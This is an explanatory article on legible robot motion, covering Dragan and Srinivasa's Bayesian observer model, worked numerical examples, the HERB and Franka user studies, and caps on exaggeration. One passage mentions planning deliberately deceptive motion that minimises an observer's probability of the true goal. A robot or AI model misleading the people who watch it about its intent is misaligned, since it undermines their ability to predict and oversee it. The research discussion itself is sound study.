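# Legible robot motion and the robot's model of how people infer its goal

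## Legible and predictable motion, and the robot's model of its observer

Legible motion lets an observer quickly and confidently infer the robot's goal. For example, a robot hand might reach for one of two bottles that stand close together on a table. If the hand heads straight for the bottle on the right, it covers much of the distance before an observer can tell which bottle it will grasp. Swinging out to the right first lets the observer discount the left bottle sooner, but makes the path slightly longer. It also makes the motion less predictable, because someone who already knew the goal would expect the hand to go straight.

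Most robot motion is not planned to show people the robot's goal. A planner for an industrial arm, for example, looks for a path that reaches the goal without hitting anything. In her 2015 doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan calls this functional motion and adds that planners that sample paths at random can return a different path on every run. This hardly matters when the robot works alone, but it matters a good deal when a person and a robot clear a table together, because the person decides what to pick up next by guessing where the robot's hand is going.

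*Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) includes the person watching the robot in the planning problem. The robot is the actor, the agent whose behaviour the person interprets, and the person is the observer, who watches the actor and infers its goal. To choose a legible path before it moves, the robot needs an observer model, which describes how the observer gets from the motion she has seen so far to a belief about the goal.

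### Two inferences in opposite directions

People infer goals from actions and predict actions from goals. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, call these inferences "action-to-goal" and "goal-to-action". Someone who sees a friend busy at the coffee machine predicts a cup of coffee. Someone who knows that the friend wants coffee predicts that she will fetch water and heat it. Dragan and Srinivasa associate each inference with a property of motion. Motion is legible when it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. It is predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects.

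Robotics research before 2013 often did not distinguish legible motion from predictable motion. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, observe that the literature tended to describe legibility as an effect of predictability, so that a robot that moved as people expected would also make its intentions clear. Some planners therefore imitated human demonstrations to make motion legible. Others kept the robot where the person could see it, or borrowed techniques from animated film such as anticipation.

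Predictable motion is the motion people expect for a given goal. It is also legible if no other goal would explain it, because an observer can then identify the goal at once. It is not legible when several goals explain it equally well, as with two bottles side by side. Dragan and Srinivasa compare this with handwriting. A diary is in its writer's usual hand, which anyone who knows the writer would expect, but strangers may be unable to read it. Writing for others takes more effort and looks different.

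*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes predictable motion as maximising the probability of the motion given the goal, and legible motion as maximising the probability of the goal given the motion. A single path may do both, but is not guaranteed to.

### The psychology behind the model

Inferring a goal from an action is harder than it feels. Csibra and Gergely give the example of a friend pouring water from a bottle into a cup. She may want to fill the cup, empty the bottle, measure the water or cool the cup. An observer can't tell which from the pouring alone and has to make a further assumption.

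An observer could assume that an action will lead to whatever it led to last time, but this doesn't help with an action she has never seen. She could also ask what she would want if she moved like that, but this works poorly for an actor whose body differs from hers. Or she could ask which end state the action would bring about efficiently, given the obstacles in the way. This third method assumes that actions serve to bring about goals, and do so by the most efficient means available in the actor's situation. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, call this assumption the principle of rational action and propose that one-year-olds already use it to interpret actions, without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone.

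Csibra and Gergely describe one of the supporting experiments in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998). Infants watched a small circle repeatedly approach a large one by jumping over a rectangle between them. The experimenters then removed the rectangle, so jumping was no longer the efficient way to reach the large circle. The infants looked longer when the small circle repeated its familiar jump than when it took a new, straight path. Longer looking is the usual sign of surprise in such studies.

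Other studies found the same expectation of efficiency when the actors were hands, puppets and robots. Dragan gives this evidence as one reason for basing a robot's observer model on that expectation. The other reason is that roboticists already had good mathematics for efficient behaviour.

Cognitive science provided a way to turn the principle into a calculation. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005) start from a model of how a roughly rational agent acts given a goal, and invert it to obtain the probability of each goal given the action. They named this approach in the title of their 2009 paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Dragan and Srinivasa apply it to robot arms, where the action is a continuous path and the observer has to infer the goal before the path is complete.

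### From expected cost to a probability for each goal

The observer model begins with the expected cost function, C, which assigns a number to every path. The model assumes that the observer expects the robot to keep this number low. Path length is the simplest choice for C, but Dragan and Srinivasa mostly use the squared speed summed over the motion, which is lowest for a straight line at constant speed. C describes what the observer expects, so it may be unrelated to the energy the robot uses or the wear on its joints. The most predictable path to a goal is the one with the lowest C.

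An observer would not be dumbfounded by a path that strays a little from the cheapest one. The model therefore gives every path some probability and lets it fall exponentially as the cost rises:

P(path | goal) ∝ exp(−C(path))

Dragan derives this form from the principle of maximum entropy. If all we know about the observer is the average cost she expects of the robot, many probability distributions over paths fit. The maximum-entropy distribution, which adds the fewest assumptions, has the form exp(−λC), where the multiplier λ sets how steeply probability drops with cost. Dragan then absorbs λ into C, so the scale of C includes an assumption about how strictly the observer expects the robot to keep to the lowest-cost path.

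Now the hand has moved from its start S to a point Q, and the observer is weighing a set of candidate goals. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each candidate G:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(S→Q | G) · P(G)

The last factor is the prior, the probability the observer gave to G before anything moved. In the absence of other information the model makes it equal for all candidates. The factor before it is the probability of seeing this stretch of motion if G is the goal. To find it, take all the paths from S to G, each weighted by its probability, and ask what share of that weight belongs to paths that begin with the stretch from S to Q:

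P(S→Q | G) = exp(−C(S→Q)) · ∫ exp(−C(Q→G)) ÷ ∫ exp(−C(S→G))

The integral in the numerator is over every path from Q to G, and the integral in the denominator is over every path from S to G. This step assumes that the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its parts.

For a point moving on a plane a computer can evaluate the integrals. For an arm with many joints the space of paths is too large, and Dragan turns to Laplace's method. The value of exp(−C) drops so fast away from the cheapest path that this path and its near neighbours supply almost the whole integral. One can then replace the integral by exp(−V), where V is the cost of the cheapest path, times a constant that depends on how sharply the cost rises around it. If C is quadratic the constant is the same for every goal and cancels. What remains is the posterior, the probability of each goal after the observer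 has seen the motion:

P(G | S→Q) ∝ P(G) · exp(−C(S→Q) − V(Q,G)) ÷ exp(−V(S,G))

Here V(Q,G) is the minimum cost of a path from Q to G. The formula adds the cost of the motion so far to the minimum cost of reaching G from the current position, then subtracts the minimum cost of reaching G from the start. The result is the extra cost of the detour the observed motion represents if G is the goal. The probability of G falls exponentially with this extra cost, so if the hand seems to be taking a roundabout path to an object, that object is probably not its goal.

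The legibility score measures how well a whole path does by this standard:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to time t) · f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The score is the average probability of the true goal over the motion, weighted by f(t). Dragan and Srinivasa suggest f(t) = T − t, where T is the duration, so the weight declines steadily to zero and the first half of the motion carries three quarters of the total. Weighting the early motion more heavily is reasonable because everyone knows the goal once the hand has arrived. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) uses the same posterior and score, with path length as C. Since path length is not quadratic, the cancelling constant is only an approximation there.

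To produce a legible path, the robot starts with the most predictable one and adjusts it in small steps that raise its legibility score. This procedure can stop at a path that is better than similar paths but not the best overall, so the result depends on the starting path.

Dragan distinguishes this search from ordinary goal inference. An observer inferring a goal compares the possible goals and picks the most probable one. A robot designed to convey its goal also has to compare goals, because the observer will, but it picks a path. A path can therefore be highly probable given its goal and still convey that goal badly.

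### A worked example

Let the hand start at (0, 0), with the target bottle at (3, 10) and the other bottle at (−3, 10). Both bottles are 10.44 units from the start. C is path length, and the observer initially assigns each bottle a probability of 0.5. One path runs straight to the target through (0.6, 2). The other goes first to (2, 2), then straight to the target.

| | Straight path, at (0.6, 2) | Bent path, at (2, 2) |
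|---|---|---|
| Distance covered | 2.09 | 2.83 |
| Shortest way on to the true goal | 8.35 | 8.06 |
| Shortest way on to the other goal | 8.77 | 9.43 |
| Detour if the true goal is the target | 0 | 0.45 |
| Detour if the other goal is the target | 0.42 | 1.82 |
| Probability of the true goal | 0.60 | 0.80 |

On the straight path, the detour for the wrong bottle is only 0.42, so the observer model still gives that bottle a probability of 0.40. The bend adds a detour for both bottles, but far more for the wrong one, which raises the probability of the true goal to 0.80. This comparison slightly favours the bent path, because the hand has travelled somewhat further at (2, 2) than at (0.6, 2). After the same distance on the straight path, the probability of the true goal is 0.65, and it reaches 0.80 only when the hand is nearly halfway to the bottle.

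The bent path is 10.89 units long, only 4 percent longer than the straight one. At constant speed, and with the weighting T − t, the legibility score rises from about 0.70 to about 0.78. However, an observer who knows the goal would expect the bent path less, since exp(−C) in the observer model makes it 0.64 times as probable as the straight path.

This departure from the efficient path to make the other candidate goals less probable is called exaggeration, and animators have long taught it as a principle of their craft. In Dragan and Srinivasa's work, it resulted from maximising the score and was not programmed in. Bottles closer together would require more exaggeration, since the straight path would stay ambiguous for longer. Within the model, more exaggeration keeps raising the score. A path bent through (4, 2) is 20 percent longer than the straight one and gives the true goal a probability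 of 0.93 at the bend. Real observers' inferences stop matching the model when exaggeration goes too far, so Dragan and Srinivasa limit how inefficient a legible path can be.

### When the predictable path is also the legible one

Exaggerating the motion gains little if the efficient path already makes the other candidate goals improbable. Goyal and colleagues mention a corridor in which the robot may be heading for either end. If the ends are 10 units away in opposite directions and C is path length, the probability of one end reaches 0.98 once the robot has moved 2 units towards it.

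Legibility and predictability also coincide when the true goal lies between two others. Suppose three bottles stand at (−3, 10), (0, 10) and (3, 10), and the robot is reaching for the middle one. When its hand is at (0, 2), on the straight path, the middle bottle has a probability of only 0.36 of being the goal. If the hand drifts to (1, 2), that probability falls to 0.34 and the right bottle becomes the most likely goal at 0.44. Drifting left makes the left bottle the most likely goal in the same way. The straight path is therefore the most legible one available, but it is still not very legible, because the arrangement of the goals limits how legible any path can be.

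### An actor that is wrong about its observer

Csibra and Gergely note that an observer who reasons soundly will still attribute the wrong goal to an actor if she knows too little about its constraints or the situation. For example, a person who does not know that a robot's elbow bends only one way may see intent in a movement that the joint forced.

A robot planning legible motion chooses its signals using a model of the observer. That model is misspecified if it differs from how the real observer infers the robot's goal. The robot will then choose the path that would best inform the modelled observer, but the real one may learn less from it than from a straight reach, or may come to believe something false. The legibility score won't reveal the error, because the robot computes it from the same model. Dragan's thesis also uses the observer model to plan deceptive motion, by minimising the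 probability of the true goal. A robot with a misspecified model can deceive people in the same way even while its planner maximises that probability under the model.

How much damage does a wrong observer model do, and what repairs it? The answer depends on which part is wrong. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) notes that formulations of legible planning differ in what the robot tries to communicate, in how the observer infers and in what information she has. In the formalism above, these are the places where an error can enter:

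- The expected cost function may not be the observer's. People may expect something other than the shortest or smoothest path, and they need not agree with one another. In the 2013 experiment, viewers of a two-armed robot did not find its straight reach the more predictable one.

- The candidate goals may be incomplete. Suppose the observer in the worked example also has a third bottle in mind, at (6, 10), which the robot's model leaves out. When the hand reaches (2, 2) on its helpful bend, she gives the third bottle 0.53 and the true goal 0.38. On the straight path, at (0.6, 2), the true goal would still have been slightly ahead, with 0.39 against 0.36. The candidates can also be of the wrong kind, as when a pedestrian wants to know on which side a robot will pass her and the robot signals its final destination.

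- The observer may not see what the robot supposes. The posterior takes in the whole motion from S to Q, as if she had watched all of it from a good angle. Somebody who sits at the end of the table and looks along the line of the bottles will hardly notice a swing towards or away from her.

- She may be less attentive or less exact than the model. Goyal and colleagues divide C by a parameter, which they also write λ, and let higher values stand for a more distracted pedestrian. (Dragan's λ multiplies the cost, so it works the other way round.) If the parameter is 2 in the worked example, the probabilities of 0.60 and 0.80 shrink to 0.55 and 0.67. As it grows without limit, all candidates become equally probable and the motion tells the observer nothing.

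- She may or may not assume that the robot is signalling. The formalism supposes a literal observer, one who takes the actor to be simply pursuing its goal efficiently. To her the bend is a slightly clumsy reach, less clumsy for the right bottle than for the left. The robot, however, has bent its path on purpose. A pragmatic observer, who assumes that the actor chooses its behaviour in order to inform, may read the same bend differently, and may also draw conclusions from a straight path on the ground that the robot could have bent it and did not.

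## The HERB study: observers expected a different kind of motion

A straight reach is predictable only if people expect the robot to reach straight. Dragan and colleagues tested this in 2013, hypothesizing that the same reaching task can have one path that people find more predictable and another that they find more legible. Dragan and Srinivasa described the experiment again in their 2014 article.

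The researchers recruited 432 people online and showed them slow videos of a reach for one of two objects close together. Some saw a point moving across a screen, some saw the two-armed mobile robot HERB, and some saw a human. This let the researchers compare a robot with a human, and a simple actor with more complex ones.

Each actor performed two reaches, one with the higher predictability score, exp(−C), and one with the higher legibility score. HERB's straight reach scored 0.54 for predictability, against 0.42 for a reach that swung out to the right. The swinging reach scored 0.67 for legibility, against 0.63 for the straight one, a slight advantage even under the model. HERB's timing, elbow position and finger movements were the same in both videos, so the videos differed mainly in the path of the hand. The researchers cropped out the human's head because viewers might otherwise have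 inferred the goal from the human's gaze.

To measure predictability, the researchers showed people the actor in its starting position and asked them to imagine the path it would take to the goal. People drew this path on a plan of the scene, so they settled on an expectation before seeing any motion. They then watched the video and rated from 1 to 7 how well the motion matched what they expected. Each person in this part of the study saw both reaches by a single actor, because watching one actor might change what they expected of another.

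A different group of people took part in the legibility test. Each person watched one video and stopped it as soon as they thought they knew which object the actor was after. The researchers scored wrong answers as zero and gave right answers a higher score the earlier they came.

### What people expected and how soon they knew the goal

On average, people rated the theoretically predictable reach 0.8 points higher than the legible one. The effect was small, with the choice of path explaining about 2% of the variation in ratings (eta squared = .02). Ratings also differed between the actors. People clearly found the straight path more predictable for the point robot, but for HERB they found the swinging reach at least as predictable as the straight one. Their drawings fit these ratings. Most paths they drew for the point and the human were straight, while those for HERB were split between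 straight lines and lines resembling the legible reach.

The result for the human is less certain than the article suggests. Dragan and Srinivasa count it as support for their hypothesis, but they report an adjusted p-value of 0.28, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Dragan repeats the figure and the conclusion in her thesis. The figure may be a misprint for 0.028. Elsewhere in the 2014 article, they report a p-value of 0.45 for a difference they call significant, although its t-statistic of 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom corresponds to an unadjusted p-value of about 0.02.

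In the legibility test, the legible reaches scored 6.75 on average and the predictable ones 5.73. This difference was statistically significant (p = .019) but again small, with an eta squared of .02. Guessing at a random moment would have scored 2.5.

This score treats someone who guesses wrong as if she would stay wrong for the rest of the motion, though she has an even chance of being right before it starts and will know the answer once the hand arrives. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore also estimated the probability of a correct inference at each moment, and it was higher for the legible reaches throughout. The advantage was strong for the point robot and HERB and weaker for the human. People who watched the human's legible reach usually named the right object, but they took longer to decide. The researchers suspect that people have such firm expectations of human movement that even a small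 departure makes them hesitate. If so, a person should exaggerate less than a robot.

### Five people, five ways to reach for a bottle

To find out why HERB was different, the researchers asked five people without a technical background how they thought it would reach for the bottle, and why. Each of them described a different motion or gave a different reason:

- One thought that the hand was too big to go straight without knocking over the other object, so it would come from the right.
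- One also expected it to come from the right, but because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- One thought that HERB was not flexible enough to reach as people do. She expected it to move one joint at a time, along two straight lines that met at a point on the right.
- One expected a grasp from above, which would suit HERB's hand better.
- One expected HERB to push against the other object and use it as a prop.

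The cost function in the robot's model was therefore wrong for HERB. It assumed that people expect smooth, direct motion, but these five people cared about collisions, caution, stiff joints and the shape of a hand. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that each of them expected a different cost function, and that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the individual observer.

The five answers could also come from one shared idea of efficiency and five different beliefs about HERB's body. A person who thinks the hand is too big may use the same standard as the planner, the shortest safe path, but disagree about which paths are safe. The formalism doesn't separate these cases, because C stands for everything the observer expects of the motion, but they call for different remedies. Seeing the hand at work might correct a false belief about its size, but it might not change a person's idea of what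 makes a movement efficient.

Making C more tolerant wouldn't help much either. If the model let probability fall more slowly with cost, both the straight and the swinging reach would become fairly probable, and the model would better match the group's mixed drawings. But it would then describe a single observer who is unsure what HERB will do. The people in the follow-up had definite but different expectations, and someone who expects a grasp from above will be surprised by either reach.

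Dragan's thesis reports another follow-up, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from unfamiliarity. Sixteen people first watched HERB make a predictable reach for an object in a different place. They then saw the two original reaches and chose the one that better matched their expectation. This time 70 percent chose the straight reach.

Dragan gives a p-value of .0251, the one-sided probability of getting at least 22 out of 32 choices by chance. The same proportion from 16 choices, 11 out of 16, would give about 0.11, so the result is significant only if each person made two choices and we can treat them as independent. Even if the result is significant, 30 percent of the choices went against the straight reach.

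### Why HERB's swing still conveyed its goal

People found HERB's swing no less predictable than the straight reach, yet the swing helped them infer the robot's goal. This is possible because a legible path only has to fit the true goal better than it fits the other goals.

When the observer compares the two bottles, the cost of the motion so far is the same for both and cancels out of the posterior. The comparison then depends on how much closer, in terms of cost, the motion has brought the hand to each bottle. Predictability, however, depends on the cost of the whole path. A wrong C can therefore make predictions of what motion people expect much worse, with little effect on predictions of which goal they will infer.

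The effect of a modelling error on legibility depends on the kind of error. In the worked example, the bend was a detour of 0.45 for the right bottle and 1.82 for the left, so the right one had a probability of 0.80. An observer who expects a robot to keep well clear of the other bottle would see the bend as the normal way to reach the right bottle, with no detour. If the detour for the left bottle stays at 1.82, the probability of the right one rises to 0.86, so the bend is more legible to her than the model predicted.

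An observer with a different belief could learn nothing from the same swing. If she thinks HERB's joints force its hand out to the right at the start of every reach, she would expect the swing for either bottle and still give each a probability of 0.50. The person who expected HERB to move one joint at a time may have been such an observer, depending on whether she would have expected the same first movement towards the other object.

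The arrangement of the objects also helped HERB. The object that people thought it might knock over was also the other candidate goal, so swinging away from it both avoided a collision and ruled out a goal. These two purposes can conflict when the obstacle is something else. In an example from Dragan's thesis, a wall stands on the side towards which the robot would exaggerate its motion, so the legible path goes closer to the wall than a path that avoids obstacles. People who expect a careful robot might find the legible path strange.

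This explanation goes beyond what the experiment measured. Different people took the two tests, so nobody knows whether those who expected HERB to swing were also quicker to infer its goal. The significance test for legibility also covered all three actors together and found no significant difference between them, which is weaker evidence than a separate result for HERB would be.

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites several earlier studies as verifying that legible motion conveys a robot's intent better. But Kebüde, Eteke and Sezgin found that exaggeration made a robot's intent harder to read, though several other cues led to faster and more accurate guesses. They showed 30 people a simulated robot reaching for an object with different combinations of cues, and asked them to guess the target during the motion.

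### Teaching people how the robot moves

If the robot's C differs from the observer's, one can change either. The robot could learn C from paths that the observer demonstrates, or from people's judgements of its motion. Learning from demonstrations is difficult because novices struggle to give good ones and the computation becomes intractable for an arm with many joints. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tried the opposite and let people learn the robot's C by watching it move.

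The HERB study used a narrow task to make learning easy. HERB reached for a bottle at one of 15 grid points on a table. Twenty-five people recruited online watched the reaches for 13 of these points, from the simplest to the most complex, and were told to work out how the robot moves. HERB's paths came from CHOMP, a motion planner that keeps joint speeds low and the arm away from obstacles.

Everyone took the same test of six situations before and after this training. Two of the situations also appeared in the training. Two had a different starting position or an extra obstacle, and two used the remaining points on the grid, which lay at the limits of the task. In each situation, people first described the motion they expected. They then watched three videos of HERB and picked the one that matched their expectation, or none. The paths differed by at least 20 centimetres at the hand or the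 elbow, so people did not have to notice fine detail.

People picked HERB's actual motion from three videos 62 percent of the time before the training and 77 percent after it. Random guessing would have given 33 percent. The starting figure is higher than the first study might suggest, but this time there was only one bottle on the table, so people didn't have to think about what HERB would do with a second. They also only had to choose a video rather than produce a path of their own.

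The training worked best for situations that people had already seen, where they reached 84 percent. It made no difference at the limits of the task. People still felt they had learned to predict HERB in new situations, and rated their confidence at 5.76 out of 7.

Dragan and Srinivasa then repeated the study with motion that people would find less natural. They changed the cost function so that HERB used its shoulder more and its wrist less, the opposite of what people do when they reach. Accuracy rose from 34 percent to 48 percent. This gain of 14 percentage points was almost the same as the 15 points for the more natural motion, but people started little better than chance and ended well below where the other group had started. The naturalness of the motion thus affected how predictable it became more than it affected how much people learned.

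The wrong answers help to explain this, because they show that the training only partly changed what people expected. In some situations, one of the other two videos showed the natural motion that CHOMP would have planned. In these cases, people picked HERB's actual motion 29 percent of the time before the training and 43 percent afterwards. But 48 percent still picked the natural motion, even though they had just watched HERB move differently 13 times.

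Learning a cost function from examples is also hard. Each of HERB's arms can move in seven independent ways, and many cost functions would explain the same 13 reaches. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people may struggle with this complexity as learning algorithms do. People did no better with 21 example reaches than with 13, and somewhat worse with 29. The researchers did not know why and warned that the drop might be due to chance.

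### When familiarity brings people too close

Predictable motion should make it easier to work next to a robot, so the researchers also tested how close people were willing to stand. They told 16 people that HERB was about to reach for an object and asked them to stand beside the robot, as close as they could while still feeling sure the arm would not hit them. After the training, they stood about 7 inches closer.

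The average distance was then close to the actual safe distance, but individuals differed, and 8 of the 16 stood too close. Five of these had watched the natural motion and three the less natural one. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer because it stops people from trusting the robot too much. The evidence for this is thin, since the effect of training on excessive trust was only marginally significant (p = .059) and each group had only eight people.

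### Showing people what the robot doesn't do

In *Varying How We Teach*, Horter, Glassman and colleagues used a similar test with a different robot, a single Franka arm. They wanted people to learn a very unnatural motion, in which the arm turns one joint at a time, starting with the wrist. Of the other two videos in each test, one showed natural motion planned with CHOMP, and the other showed the joint-by-joint motion starting with the shoulder.

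People who had not been taught picked the natural motion in 89.9 percent of their answers and the wrist-first motion in 2.0 percent. This suggests more agreement about robot arms than the HERB interviews did. Nearly everyone preferred smooth, coordinated motion to joints that turn in sequence, although one of the five people interviewed had expected HERB to move its joints in sequence. The two findings are compatible, because a choice between three videos can show a broad preference but doesn't let people propose a grasp from above or a push against another object. A robot could therefore use a common C to avoid motions that almost everyone finds odd and still be wrong about the path a particular person expects.

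A second group watched 14 examples of the wrist-first motion and then picked it 52.4 percent of the time. The table compares this with the results for HERB.

| Motion | Without examples | After watching examples |
|---|---|---|
| HERB, natural | 62% | 77% |
| HERB, less natural | 34% | 48% |
| Franka arm, wrist first | 2% | 52% |

The HERB figures compare the same people before and after training, while the Franka arm figures compare separate groups. In both studies, people who learned an unnatural motion were correct about half the time, although starting accuracy differed widely between the studies.

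A third group did better after Horter and colleagues showed them the correct motion side by side with the shoulder-first one and told them which was correct. The idea comes from a theory of classroom learning, according to which people grasp a concept better if they also see what falls outside it. In terms of the observer model, the two examples show which path C should assign a low value and which a high one.

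This group picked the right motion 70.2 percent of the time, after seeing only 7 target positions instead of 14. Overall, it did not differ significantly from the group that saw only correct examples (p = .08). In new situations the gap was wider, at 72.4 percent against 50.0 percent (reported p = .01). But the test has 78 degrees of freedom for about 40 people, so the researchers appear to have counted two results from each person as independent, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

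## Exaggeration carried too far: observers who suspect a goal the robot left out

An observer who shares the robot's expected cost function can still misread its motion if she considers an explanation that the robot's model leaves out. Exaggeration makes this more likely. If the robot's hand swings so far out that neither bottle seems a sensible goal, she may conclude that the robot has another goal or has broken down. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) encountered this problem in *Generating Legible Motion* when they automated legible motion planning.

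### Climbing the legibility score

The planner starts with the most predictable path, represented as a series of points, and computes the gradient of the legibility score. For each point, the gradient gives the direction in which a small shift would raise the score fastest. The planner shifts each point in that direction, spreads the shift over the rest of the path to keep the motion smooth, and repeats the calculation on the new path.

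Dragan explains that the gradient pushes each point on the path in the direction that lowers the cost of reaching the true goal, and away from directions that lower the cost of reaching any other candidate. Each wrong goal contributes in proportion to its current probability, so the path bends mostly away from the most probable one.

When C is squared speed, a simple formula gives the lowest cost of reaching each goal. The planner can then find a legible path in real time, even for an arm with seven joints. Obstacles make this harder because the planner has to estimate those costs. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a crude estimate might be enough, since an error matters only if it changes which paths are legible.

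Goals that are close to the robot, like goals that are close together, require more exaggeration because the hand could still turn to the wrong one with little extra effort. The weighting f(t) also changes the path. If nearly all the weight falls on the first moments, the robot signals its goal at the very start.

### Why the climb need not stop

With two candidate goals and squared speed as C, the push on each point takes a simple form:

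push ∝ P(true goal) · P(other goal) · (true goal − other goal)

The last factor is the difference between the positions of the two goals, so the push has the same direction wherever the hand is. For the two bottles in the worked example, it points right. The two probabilities determine its strength, which decreases as the left bottle becomes less probable but never reaches zero, because that probability never does.

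Once the hand is to the right of the target, moving farther right takes it away from both bottles. The score still rises, because the cost of reaching the left bottle grows faster than the cost of reaching the right one. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that maximising the score can make a robot arbitrarily unpredictable.

Something similar happens in the worked example, where C is path length. A path bent through (6, 2) is 42 percent longer than the straight one and gives the true goal a probability of 0.97 at the bend. Bending the path through (10, 2) instead makes it twice as long as the straight one and raises that probability to 0.99.

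These numbers are so high because the model only compares the candidate goals with one another, and their probabilities have to add up to 1. If the motion fits both bottles badly, the one it fits less badly still gets nearly all the probability, whereas a real observer can reject both.

### A cap on the cost

Dragan and Srinivasa solve this by letting the planner raise the legibility score only while C ≤ β, where β is a fixed cap. They call the paths that meet this condition the trust region, because they trust the observer model only for those paths.

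Well below the cap, the planner works as before. When a step would take the path over the cap, the planner changes the step:

new path = old path + step size · smoothing · (gradient of legibility − μ · gradient of C)

μ is zero as long as the cap has no effect, which gives the original, unconstrained update. When the path reaches the cap, μ becomes just large enough to hold C at β. The planner then drops the part of the step that would raise C and keeps the part that improves legibility without raising C. If the path has ended up slightly over the cap, the same step brings it back.

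### Seven caps and a plateau

Dragan and Srinivasa expected legibility to rise with β at first, then fall once the motion became too strange. To test this, they planned seven paths, each with a different cap β, for a point robot heading for one of two goals. The tightest cap allowed no exaggeration and produced the straight path, which they label β = 0. The other caps were 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320.

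They recruited 320 people online and kept 297 responses after excluding incomplete ones and those from people who failed an attention check. Each person watched one slow, 28-second video and stopped it when they felt confident about the goal. The researchers scored the answers as in the HERB study.

In the journal version, Dragan and Srinivasa report that the cap explained about 20 percent of the variation in the scores (eta squared = .2), ten times as much as the choice of path had explained in the HERB study. Every path with a cap of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and the average score was highest at β = 40.

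Beyond 40, the scores levelled off instead of falling as predicted, and the average at 320 was not significantly lower than at 40. Dragan and Srinivasa could rule out a drop of more than 2.81 points, though only just (p = .05).

The times at which people stopped the video suggest why. At high values of β, they tended to answer near the start or wait until the end. An extreme path veers to one side at once, which is a strong early hint, and people who answered then saw little of the odd motion that followed. The scores therefore contained little information about the middle of the path.

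### Asking people halfway through

In a follow-up with 90 people, Dragan and Srinivasa chose the stopping point themselves. They showed the first half of the motion for β = 0, 40 or 320, then asked people to name the goal and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They counted a confident wrong answer against a path.

Confidence was higher at 40 than at either extreme, and the overall difference between the three groups was significant (p = .03). For the comparison between 40 and 320, the 2014 article prints a p-value of 0.45, which does not fit the t-statistic. The 2013 paper and Dragan's thesis contain the same mismatch. The printed value is probably a typo for 0.045, which is about what the t-statistic gives after the correction for multiple comparisons that the researchers used in their main experiment. If so, the difference between 40 and 320 was barely significant.

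The evidence that people suspected another goal is stronger. Dragan and Srinivasa also asked people how strongly they believed the robot was heading for neither of the two goals. This belief was much stronger at 320 than at 40 (t(57) = 5.7, p < .001). The question may have suggested the idea to some people, but both groups answered it, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Suspecting another goal did not stop people from picking the right one of the two. Dragan and Srinivasa plot the success rates on an axis that starts at 80 percent, so most people seem to have named the right goal even at 320. The extreme path still favoured the true goal over the other, as the model predicts. But people were less sure of their answer, which might make a person working beside a robot hesitate.

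The abstract of the 2013 paper states that confidence falls significantly outside the trust region. The experiments support this for one scene with a simple point robot, but they don't show where the region ends. More exaggeration stopped helping at about 40 and had become harmful by 320. The follow-up skipped 80 and 160, so the harm could begin anywhere between 40 and 320.

### Adding "something else" to the model

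Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that the cap keeps the robot away from paths for which the observer model's assumptions fail, but does not correct the model's account of what people infer from such paths. People may suspect a goal that the model left out, which Dragan calls the "something else" hypothesis. She treats the cap as an approximate way of keeping that hypothesis's probability low. Because the cap limits a path's total cost, no part of the path can make the candidate goals look too implausible.

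A more direct fix is to include the hypothesis in the model. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) does this by adding an "unknown model" to the explanations the observer considers. It stands for the possibility that the observer does not understand the robot at all, perhaps because the robot has malfunctioned. The unknown model gives every behaviour the same small probability, as if the robot were acting at random. The observer initially considers this model less likely than the other explanations.

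Ordinary motion fits one of the known goals much better than it fits the unknown model, so the unknown model stays improbable. As the motion becomes stranger, the known goals explain it less well, while the unknown model explains it as well as before. Sreedharan and colleagues call behaviour explicable if it still fits one of the explanations the observer had in mind. *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI* (2021) adds that inexplicable behaviour shows the observer that her beliefs about the agent were wrong.

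In the worked example, suppose "something else" starts with one twentieth of the weight of either bottle, and no motion counts against it. The table shows the probabilities when the hand reaches the given point. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| Hand at | Extra path length | True goal, two bottles only | True goal, with "something else" | "Something else" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
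| (0.6, 2), straight path | 0% | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| (2, 2) | 4% | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| (3, 2) | 11% | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| (4, 2) | 20% | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| (6, 2) | 42% | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

With only two bottles in the model, a wider bend always raises the probability of the true goal. With the extra hypothesis, that probability peaks at about 0.78, near (2.7, 2), and then falls. A robot using this model would stop widening its bend without needing a separate cap.

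A model that includes "something else" as a possible goal would still need a prior probability for it, which somebody has to choose. Dragan notes that even an exact calculation, in place of her approximation, would depend on prior probabilities that one would have to tune or learn. In the example, the best bend is near (2, 2) if "something else" starts with a fifth of a bottle's prior probability, and near (3.6, 2) if it starts with a hundredth.

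### An object the robot left out

An observer's vague suspicion that the goal is "something else" grows only when the motion fits none of the known goals. But if she has in mind a particular object that the robot's model omits, even a slight exaggeration can mislead her.

Sreedharan and colleagues describe an office robot that can move down, left and right but never up. Its manager thinks it usually fetches coffee or delivers mail. The robot is going for the coffee and picks a route from which it can no longer reach the mail. The manager could infer the goal from this route if coffee and mail were the only possibilities, but the manager knows that the robot also empties the trash, and the route is consistent with that too. Sreedharan and colleagues argue that adding some clutter to a scene can make a previously legible motion illegible.

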